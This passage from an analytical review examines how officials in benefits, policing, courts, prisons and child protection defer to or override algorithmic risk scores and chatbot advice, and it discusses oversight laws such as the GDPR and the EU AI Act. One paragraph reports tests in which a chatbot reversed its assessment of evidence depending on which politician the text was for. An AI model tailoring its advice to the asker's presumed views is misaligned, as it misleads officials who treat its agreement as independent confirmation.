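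The caseworkers' clearest failing was their inability to tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it had been was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality or change as they worked through the questions. They also rejected a good deal of correct advice. On difficult questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot answered only 65 per cent correctly, although they would have scored 100 per cent by always agreeing with it. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the caseworkers well, because the same people accepted too much wrong advice and rejected too much correct advice.

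The experiment is only a limited test of selective adherence. The researchers varied the client's age and gender on questions where neither changed the correct answer, and caseworkers were equally accurate for every kind of client, with or without suggestions. But factual questions about rules leave little room for stereotypes. The researchers also did not record what each caseworker would have answered alone, so they could not compare advice that matched the caseworker's own answer with advice that contradicted it.

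Outside the experiment, a caseworker using a chatbot would have to phrase her own questions. The chatbot the study was modelled on correctly answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but only 76 per cent when it had to answer freely. About 37 per cent of participants failed an attention test, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are also distracted. Caseworkers may also stop using a tool. During a 14-week pilot of an assistive chatbot in Los Angeles, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

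### Does fluent text change the pattern?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, give advice as fluent prose with reasons, whereas risk tools give a number. Officials already use language models widely, but no experiment appears to have given a model's advice to officials who decide cases for a public authority. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that frontline public workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for using it. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* lists automation bias and selective adherence among the errors that civil servants "may develop" when they use AI to design policy, and calls for more research.

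The caseworker experiment comes closest to testing the effect of fluent text, but it cannot isolate that effect. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing them, and no group received the same answers in a bare form, such as "option B". Caseworkers might have followed the bare answers just as often.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) did vary the wording, in an experiment with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers, who link households to the public health system, were all women and had an average of 15 years in the job. None had used a chatbot based on a language model before. In each of four tasks, they read a health question and a chatbot's reply, then said whether they would follow the advice. Half of the replies were wrong.

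Each reply gave the same advice either neutrally, by reporting what most health workers in the area did, by telling the story of a named colleague, or by citing health department guidelines. For example, one question was whether to keep encouraging a woman to give birth in hospital when her family resists. The wrong reply in the colleague version said that a colleague had stopped counselling in that situation, and the wrong reply in the guidelines version attributed the same advice to the department.

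The health workers liked the colleague's voice best, choosing it 84 to 90 per cent of the time when they compared it with one of the other chatbots. They also tended to trust its wrong advice. The official voice was unpopular, but it led the workers to pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent, so they were better at telling right replies from wrong ones. Both effects were stronger when the right course of action was less clear.

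Wording alone can therefore change how readily people accept wrong advice from software. Surprisingly, health workers doubted such advice more when it cited an official guideline than when it cited a colleague's story, perhaps because they know the department's real guidelines and can more easily notice when a supposed one is wrong.

The evidence is limited. The 244 answers are split across four voices and right or wrong advice, which leaves about 30 answers per combination, or about 15 when easy and ambiguous questions are counted separately. The health workers also saw fixed images of a conversation and could not ask follow-up questions.

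That restriction matters for selective adherence because a chatbot's answer can depend on who asks and how, whereas a risk score does not change with the reader's opinion. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, tested several prompts of the kind that officials might write. In some cases, telling the chatbot which politician a text was for reversed its assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. These were small tests of the software without officials, but they suggest that an official who reveals her view in a question may receive advice that agrees with it more often than chance would produce, and then treat that advice as independent confirmation. Testing this would require officials to write their own questions, which neither the American nor the Indian experiment allowed.

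### How far does design explain the disagreement?

| People tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 340 American judges (Skeem and colleagues) | No risk assessment | No average change; harsher on the poorer defendant, milder on the better-off one |
| 125 American caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | No suggestions | Right and wrong suggestions both had strong effects |
| 124 Dutch police officers (Selten and colleagues) | No advice; congruent against incongruent advice | More trust in congruent advice; effect of incongruent advice on choices uncertain |
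| 1,345 Dutch civil servants (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | Human consultants | Followed software less often |
| 236 American cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Human analyst | No clear difference |
| 70 national security professionals (*Measurement in AI Policy*) | 301 lay people | Heavily discounted any advice |
| 61 Indian health workers (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Same advice in other voices | More trust in wrong advice from a colleague's voice |
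| 1,221 British public managers and employees (Nagtegaal and colleagues) | Anchoring experiment | Anchors influenced judgements |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are grouped by what they compared software advice with. Neither of the two studies that compared it with a human expert's advice found that officials or cadets deferred more to the software. In all three studies with a no-advice condition, the advice changed some decisions.

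The strength of the contrary evidence explains more of the difference. Dutch civil servants could compare the score with a written evaluation, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had nothing to check a suggestion against. An official with a thick file and enough time is in a position like the civil servants', while one answering a phone enquiry from memory is more like the caseworkers.

The cases also differed in difficulty. Skeem and colleagues looked for a case on the border between probation and incarceration, while the evaluations in the Dutch files pointed clearly to one teacher. The size of an effect in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence of its likely size in another.

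The effect of participants' experience is harder to assess. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that earlier research has linked automation bias to users' experience, confidence in their own decisions, task complexity and time pressure, and that people defer less when they are accountable to others. The forecasters' distrust of advice is consistent with that research. But the caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their accuracy, and each profession faced a different task, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the task. Survey respondents also aren't held accountable for wrong decisions, whereas many American judges must stand for election.

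The two experiments with officials that randomly varied the social group of the person being assessed found selectivity in opposite directions, and their design does not explain why. Dutch civil servants were less likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a minority surname, while a risk assessment made American judges harsher on a poor defendant. A Moroccan-Dutch surname may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination than a labourer's job made the judges. The judges may also have seen employment and schooling as relevant to reoffending, whereas a surname has no bearing on teaching. The childcare benefits scandal may also help explain the Dutch result. Repeating the judges' experiment with an ethnic minority name in place of the labourer's job would show whether the kind of group matters.

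## Do the same patterns appear in officials' real decisions?

In the Dutch teacher experiments, about nine in ten respondents rejected a score that conflicted with the file. Yet staff who use some real systems reportedly leave the software's rating unchanged in 95 per cent of cases or more. The two figures are fairly easy to reconcile, because every Dutch respondent saw a case where the score conflicted with the file, while police officers and prison staff handle every case, including the many in which nothing contradicts the software.

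Two offices could both report about 95 per cent agreement with a score even if officials in one were much better at catching conflicts between the score and the file. If the file contradicts the score in 6 per cent of the first office's cases and officials reject the score in 90 per cent of those, they override it in 5.4 per cent of all cases. If the file contradicts the score in 50 per cent of the second office's cases and officials reject it in only 11 per cent of those, they override it in 5.5 per cent of all cases.

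Interpreting a real override rate requires knowing how often officials had a reason to disagree with the software and what they would have decided without it. Little of this is known about the Spanish and Polish systems with the best-known rates. There is more evidence from American courts and child protection agencies, where researchers could compare decisions made with and without a score.

### Spanish police and domestic violence

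Police in most of Spain use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program adds up their weights and assigns one of five levels, from "not appreciated" (no risk detected) to extreme, and the level determines how much police protection she gets. Officers keep the program's level in 95 per cent of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms.

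That figure comes from a 2014 thesis, and the police have since revised the form. Eticas asked the Interior Ministry for the system's data but did not get them, so it had no records to check the rate against. Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024). They may have counted again or repeated the old number. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025), and the ministry set up the new version, VioGén-2, in *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). The 95 per cent figure therefore describes the system before the overhaul.

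Under the rules that Eticas describes, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought a woman was in less danger than the program indicated had no way to record this, so the case counted as agreement. If officers wanted to raise the level in 5 of every 100 cases and lower it in another 10, the records would show 95 per cent agreement when true agreement was 85 per cent.

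Officers may not always have kept to that rule, or it may not always have applied. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the program rated a woman's risk as low. Officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, reclassified it as "not appreciated" without further enquiries. In September 2020 a national court ruled against the Interior Ministry for protecting her inadequately. The officers erred by overriding the program, so a higher override rate would not necessarily mean better protection.

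Officers also influence the level before the program calculates it. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports interviews with two police officers, who said that nearly every indicator requires the officer's own assessment. The officer has to decide, for example, whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether he forced a woman to have sex. An officer who has just made 35 such judgements will often find that the level matches her impression, because much of it comes from those judgements. If she expected a higher level, she could go back and mark another indicator instead of overriding the result. Her prejudices can affect the level in the same way, and it will then seem to confirm them independently.

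Officers can also be expected to override the program rarely when it is usually right about the cases it rates as safe. In a study of 407 cases that Martínez Garay describes, the program detected no risk in 211, and only 3 of those women reported new violence within three months. An officer who left all 211 levels unchanged would have been right in 208 cases, judging by reported violence. To protect the other three women, she would have had to identify them among 211 cases with no apparent risk.

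The rare failures can be fatal. The New York Times found that 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 homicides had a negligible or low risk level. According to Eticas, about 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. The remaining 13 per cent of cases accounted for 44 per cent of these deaths. A homicide was therefore about five times as likely in a case at the higher levels, even though police protect those women more. The comparison is rough because the homicides span many years, but it suggests that the risk level is related to the actual danger.

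More than half of the women in the review were nevertheless at levels that bring little protection, and an officer who raised the level might have helped some of them. The published numbers do not include how many of the 55 files contained evidence that should have made an officer doubt the program, so we cannot say that the officers accepted its levels too readily.

Since 2019 the program has also calculated a separate homicide risk from 13 of the indicators. When that risk is high, the program automatically raises a level of "not appreciated" or "low" to medium or high. An alert officer might once have made this correction, so the override rate could fall even if officers check as carefully as before.

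### Prison staff in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use a program called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will, for instance, commit another violent crime or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff enter the risk factors, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the rating fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators' decision matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more". El País (2021) reported him as saying that professionals changed the rating in only 1 per cent of cases. The two statements are compatible, but a 5 per cent override rate would be five times as high as a 1 per cent rate, and both figures come from interviews rather than published records.

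The override figures also cover only the rating. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that a low rating does not guarantee a prisoner's release and a high one does not prevent it. Staff can therefore accept the rating but decide against it when they consider temporary release or parole, and the override rate would not record this.

The rate does limit how many of the program's errors staff can correct. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit published by the Catalan justice department, covers the program's errors before anyone reviews its ratings. On the full 43-factor assessment, the program did not give a high rating to 72 per cent of prisoners who went on to commit another violent crime, and it gave a high rating to 10 per cent of those who did not. The auditors put reoffending at about 5 per cent overall. If violent reoffending were also 5 per cent, 1,000 prisoners would divide as follows.

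| | Rated high | Rated low or medium |
|---|---|---|
| Commit another violent crime (50) | 14 | 36 |
| Do not (950) | 94 | 856 |

The program gets 130 of these cases wrong (94 + 36). If staff change 1 per cent of ratings, they can correct at most 10 of these errors, and if they change 5 per cent, at most 50. No reviewer could foresee all 130, because a prisoner with a modest risk of reoffending sometimes does reoffend. But at an override rate of 1 per cent, the final ratings will be nearly as inaccurate as the program's, however skilled the staff are.

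Some further evidence, though weak, suggests that staff may defer to RisCanvi. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the program, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter on their own but agree with the program in 95 per cent of cases, some of them must be giving way to it. This inference is tentative because he does not specify which decisions he compared.

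Published accounts of RisCanvi's accuracy could also encourage too much trust. AlgorithmWatch and El País both say an official evaluation from 2014 found that 77 per cent of prisoners rated medium or high risk reoffended. The figure is actually the share of reoffenders whom the program had rated medium or high risk (its sensitivity). AlgorithmWatch also cites an outside researcher's finding that more than four in five predictions of reoffending in the same data were wrong. A prison officer who believed the two outlets' description would think a flagged prisoner had a 77 per cent chance of reoffending, when the true figure was below 20 per cent.

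Whether staff depart from the program's rating may also depend on the kind of person being rated. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped create RisCanvi, told AlgorithmWatch that staff would not assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner and an Afghan industrial engineer alike, whatever the program calculated. He presented this as a safeguard against bias, but it resembles what American judges did in the sentencing experiment, where the same risk assessment had a different effect depending on the defendant's education and job. Without records of which ratings staff change, and for whom, it is impossible to tell whether their changes correct the program's errors or add new ones.

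### Why officials may agree with software they do not trust

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Later accounts attributed this to a belief that the process was objective, but also to a lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react, neither of which involves trust in the software.

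The clerks' fear of their supervisors reflects an imbalance that is common in public offices. A clerk who changes a profile has to defend the change, while one who accepts it can point to the program if something goes wrong. Suppose a clerk sees 20 people a day and needs 15 minutes to justify each change. If she doubts a quarter of the profiles, acting on every doubt will take her 75 minutes a day. She will probably act only on her strongest doubts, so the records will show near-total agreement with the program even if she thinks little of it. Doubts she doesn't act on don't help the people with wrong profiles. Training her to distrust software would not help them either, but giving her more time might.

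Workload may have a similar effect in Spain. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied more on VioGén's risk level when the pandemic added to their work. This is weak evidence that workload was the cause, because the extra work was not randomly assigned and reports of violence may also have changed during lockdowns. It is consistent with laboratory research that links automation bias to time pressure.

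Some agreement would also occur by chance. If an officer and the program each placed 87 per cent of women at the two lowest risk levels, independently of each other, they would agree on whether a woman belonged at those levels in 77 per cent of cases (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.774). In practice they look at the same facts, which pushes agreement higher. A rate of 95 per cent is well above 77, but neither Spanish system has a no-advice condition to compare it with.

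### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

American judges depart from risk scores far more often. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the law made release without a money payment the default, which judges could override. In a 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. That increase eroded as judges returned to their old habits.

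Alex Albright, an economist, found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants with the same score. This is the closest real-world parallel to selective adherence, because judges were less willing to follow lenient advice when the defendant was black. Part of the racial gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more than judges elsewhere, so white defendants would have benefited more even if every judge had treated the two groups alike.

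Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after she accounted for regional trends. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Albright studied whether the judge demanded money, while Stevenson studied whether the defendant stayed in jail, and some defendants who have to pay can do so. Albright could not randomly assign race, and a judge may know things about a defendant that the court's data omit. But she compared how the same judges treated defendants with the same score, so her result is harder to explain away than a simple gap between two groups.

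Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, an economist, found that judges often departed from its recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. Judges gave black offenders longer sentences than the assessment recommended, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences.

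The effect of race may come from prejudice, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest, or from facts missing from the records. The effect of age has a more innocent explanation. Youth raises a risk score because young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. A judge may understand the risk and still think that a 19-year-old should not go to prison, so researchers who count every departure from the score as a prediction error will overstate judges' mistakes.

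Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They had to assume that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did, following the recommendations would have increased reoffending by more than the simulation estimated.

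### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies mostly compare decisions before and after a change, and other things may have changed at the same time. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, published in 2023. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score based on nine factors such as age and criminal history. The judge received the score and its recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, and decided without them in the rest.

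Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. Judges who never saw it will often have reached the same decision anyway, and the score changed decisions little on average. Rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups, and this held across gender and race.

The trial was large by the standards of this field, but it could have missed a modest effect. With two groups of about 945 cases and an outcome that occurs in about 30 per cent of them, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. It would probably have missed a change of 3 points, which would affect 150 people a year in a county with 5,000 such cases. The judges may also have learned how the score worked from the cases in which they saw it and used that knowledge in the others,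 which would make the score's effect look smaller than it was.

In a further analysis of the trial published in 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues compared the decisions judges made without the score with what the score alone would have recommended. The score alone made more mistakes overall and would have imposed cash bail more often on people who would not have offended. A judge in this court who followed every recommendation would therefore have made worse decisions, and the judges' departures from the recommendations were probably useful on the whole. The result applies to this tool and this court, and other studies have found that a more advanced model could outperform judges.

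### Do overrides improve decisions?

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang asked this about bail judges elsewhere in the United States. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on courts' random assignment of cases to judges. Random assignment means that a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants on average. The behaviour of people whom only the lenient judge releases therefore indicates how those whom the strict judge jails would have behaved.

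Of the 62 judges in the sample, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm, though some of them may have been lucky.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges also used information that the algorithm lacked, but it was not relevant. They were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will offend before trial.

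Earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues on bail decisions found a similar weakness in judges' unaided choices. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released risky people accused of minor offences and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. They released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. If judges override risk scores in the same way, they will often reject a correct score because of the most striking fact in the file.

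Most of these judges relied too little on the algorithm, whereas laws on human oversight mainly anticipate too much reliance. When the judges departed from it, they did not reliably correct its errors. The Wisconsin result is more favourable to judges, but the two studies asked different questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all the judges' decisions with the score's, while Angelova and colleagues assessed only the cases in which a judge overrode the algorithm. The studies also examined different tools, and a weak tool leaves a judge more errors to correct.

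### Call workers in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how workers who didn't know about the fault responded to the wrong scores.

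The workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the program, so they did pay attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is the best evidence that officials can notice an algorithm's errors in real work. They could look up a family's history and see that it did not fit the score, much as the Dutch respondents could compare a teacher's score with her evaluation. Call workers with less access to records, or less time for each call, might have missed the same errors. The evidence is also less reliable than an experiment because the errors came from an accidental fault, which may have affected some kinds of family more than others.

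In a 2022 paper, Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed call workers. They reported that if the county had simply followed the algorithm, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm handled badly.

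That is the opposite of what selective adherence would produce, and it resembles the Dutch civil servants' leniency towards the teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch surname. But Cheng and colleagues' comparison does not show what the gap would have been if workers had never seen a score. The algorithm could have raised the gap from 5 points to 9, or lowered it from 13, and the figures would look the same. A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, since workers could narrow it by missing children who needed help.

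Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised experiment in another American child protection agency, which allows a comparison with what would have happened without the tool. They gave teams of social workers access to an algorithm's risk score for some reports and not for others. Fewer children in the group with the score later went to hospital with injuries. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the children whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, and more of those whom it rated as low-risk, than teams without it, so the reduction in injuries did not come from following the score more closely.

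Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let the teams concentrate on other information about the family. If so, advice can improve decisions even when officials often depart from it, and the override rate would be a misleading measure of its value. The explanation needs testing in other agencies, because the improvement depends on how teams discuss a case, and not all agencies decide in teams.

### Does deference grow or fade with experience?

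Evidence from American courts suggests that algorithmic advice influences judges less over time, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected officials to trust it more as they got used to it, as pilots do. In Kentucky, the effect of the 2011 law on bail shrank as judges went back to their earlier practice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the assessment's influence on sentences decreased over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this decline should ease fears that such technology causes automation bias, though they also call for more studies that follow judges over longer periods.

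That conclusion is reasonable for judges, but judges are a special case. They are independent, they can usually depart from a score without a superior's permission, and they pursue aims that a prediction doesn't cover. A police officer or a job centre clerk has less freedom. Judges also seldom learn whether a score was right, so they have little chance to build trust in it through experience.

Judges may stop following a score because they have learned its weaknesses or because old habits are comfortable, so its fading influence is not always a sign of good judgement. Judges who have learned its weaknesses should depart from it more often where it is wrong and keep following it where it is right, while those returning to habit should depart from it about equally often in either case. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm no better than chance, which fits habit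 better than learning, although the study did not track how individual judges changed.

The reported rate of deference among Spanish police was 95 per cent in both 2014 and 2024. If officials had measured it twice, this would mean that deference had not changed. Reliance reportedly increased during the pandemic, but this could reflect either officers' greater experience with VioGén or their heavier caseloads.

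## Can reviewers who behave this way correct an algorithm's errors?

A human reviewer makes an algorithm's decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she adds. In one experiment, mostly with students, review made predictions slightly less accurate. In another, personnel and banking professionals gave a program's advice little weight and still passed on some of its discrimination. Laws in Europe and elsewhere rely on such reviewers but take little account of which errors a reviewer is likely to miss.

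### What do oversight laws assume?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A separate EU directive sets similar limits for criminal law enforcement. As worded, Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, so it relies on that person to protect whoever the decision affects.

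*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions much as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten documents about American risk tools for courts and child protection. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they imply that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

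The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many tools used in education, law enforcement and public services. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the bodies that use the systems to appoint reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one the Act names. The Act has no equivalent rule for reviewers who accept advice because they welcome it.

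These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). Risk scores for benefit claims, police work or sentencing are normally stand-alone, so the earlier date applies to most officials.

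Some tools will be exempt from the duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system influence whatever its purpose. Providers who use this exemption must still register the system in an EU database, according to Freshfields (2026).

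For oversight to work as these laws intend, reviewers have to see the wrong outputs, recognise that they are wrong and reject them, while leaving nearly all the correct outputs alone. Reviewers don't see all the wrong outputs when a program selects which cases get a careful look, as the Dutch tax authority's model did, because nobody examines the cases it wrongly lets through.

### What happens when the reviewer shares the program's prejudice?

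An invented example shows how selective adherence differs from automation bias. A program decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and catches 10 per cent of the errors that fit her prior views and 60 per cent of the others. She also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct outputs, or 5 per cent.

| | 60 of the 100 errors fit her views | 20 of the 100 errors fit her views |
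|---|---|---|
| Errors caught that fit her views | 6 | 2 |
| Other errors caught | 24 | 48 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 45 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 100 − 30 + 45 = 115 | 100 − 50 + 45 = 95 |

The reviewer and the program's overall accuracy are the same in both columns, yet review adds 15 errors in one and removes 5 in the other. If F is the number of errors that fit her views, she catches

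0.1F + 0.6(100 − F) = 60 − 0.5F

This equals her 45 wrong overrides when F is 30. Above that number, the authority would make fewer mistakes without her.

A reviewer with pure automation bias misses errors of every kind at about the same rate. Suppose she catches 30 of 100 errors, as in the first column. Suppose also that all 100 are false fraud flags, 60 on minority claimants, whom the selective reviewer distrusts, and 40 on other claimants. The reviewer with automation bias leaves 42 minority claimants and 28 others wrongly flagged, while the selective reviewer leaves 54 and 16. Selective review therefore raises the minority share of wrongly flagged claimants from 60 to 77 per cent.

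Her wrong overrides can widen the gap. If in all 45 she stops the benefits of honest minority claimants whom the program had cleared, then 99 of the 115 remaining errors fit her prejudice. An inspector who counted only overrides would see that she disagreed with the program 75 times and might conclude that she was judging the cases independently.

How many of an algorithm's errors fit reviewers' views depends on what causes the errors. A program that learns from officials' past decisions will tend to repeat their prejudices, which reviewers from the same office are poorly placed to notice. A technical fault produces errors that nobody is inclined to believe. The best evidence that officials catch mistakes comes from child protection in Allegheny County, and it concerns a technical fault.

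The program's accuracy matters too. If it gets a share e of cases wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share k of its wrong outputs and a share w of its correct ones, review reduces errors only if

ke > w(1 − e), which is the same as e > w / (k + w)

If reviewers correct 30 per cent of the program's errors (k) and wrongly change 5 per cent of its correct outputs (w), the program has to be wrong in more than 14 per cent of cases for review to reduce the total number of errors. A more accurate program leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Green describes a related difficulty, which is that authorities adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff and then ask the same staff to check them.

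Guidance from European and British data protection regulators makes the problem worse if authorities follow it mechanically. According to Green, a decision may count as solely automated under this guidance if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who overrode 10 per cent of the 1,000 cases at random would easily meet such a standard, but she would correct 10 errors and add 90, raising the total from 100 to 180.

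The example's percentages are invented, and no experiment with officials described so far measured how often they catch errors that fit their views and how often they catch errors that don't. The evidence that officials are selective at all is mixed. The example also counts all errors equally, although wrongly stopping a benefit usually does more harm than wrongly paying one.

### Students who could correct a prediction

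Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared predictions that people could adjust with predictions they had to accept. In 2021 they asked 292 people, mostly students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of American high-school pupils in a national maths test. Each participant judged 20 pupils from profiles that listed nine facts, such as race, family background and favourite subject, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

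Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers picked the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two points, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 points on average. A group of 108 participants had to accept the estimates they received. The other 184 saw each estimate prefilled as their answer and could change it.

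Participants who had to accept the estimates made predictions that were off by 17.4 points on average, compared with 18.0 points for those who could change them (p = .04). Review therefore made the predictions worse, though only by about 3 per cent. Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so rubber-stamping was not the cause. They changed the model's estimates about as often as another person's, but moved the model's by about 0.9 points less. Sele and Chugunova read this as automation bias. The bias is mild, and it is less of a concern here than the changes themselves.

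Participants were also worse at dealing with the largest errors. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates that were at least 26 points off and 64 per cent of the rest (p = .02). When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 points if the error was large and by 11.3 points if it was smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that reviewers failed to act as an emergency brake.

The design does not fully support that conclusion. Participants were given only the nine facts the model used. Large errors usually involved pupils who had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, so participants had no way to detect them. The result shows that reviewers do not correct errors they cannot detect. It is weak evidence about errors that the file could reveal, such as a fraud flag that the bank statements contradict.

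Changes made without new information mostly harm predictions that were already accurate. Suppose an estimate is 3 points too high and the reviewer moves it 10 points up or down at random. It will be off by 13 or 7 points, an average of 10. If the estimate had been 30 points too high, it would be off by 40 or 20, and the average would still be 30. Participants may not have moved estimates at random, but this would explain why so many changes reduced overall accuracy so little.

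The power to adjust did make the model more popular. Participants chose it over the other person in 66 per cent of cases when they had to accept the estimate and about 73 per cent when they could change it. Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off here, since a slightly less accurate procedure that people use may beat a better one that they avoid. Their figures allow a rough check. If everyone who avoids the model ends up off by h points, letting people adjust pays off only when

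0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27h < 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34h

which requires h to be above about 24. The alternative to the model would therefore have to be much worse than the model. In public offices, management usually decides whether staff get a tool, so the gain in popularity matters less there, although officials can still ignore what is on their screens.

### Professionals who oversaw a discriminatory program

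Participants in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, used a program designed to discriminate. The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back, which stood for repaying a loan.

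The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" programs left out gender and nationality. The 1,411 professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair program and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

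Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whichever program they had, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. They chose between two applicants, so choosing at random would have matched the advice half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either program, and those who had a program earned no more than those who decided alone.

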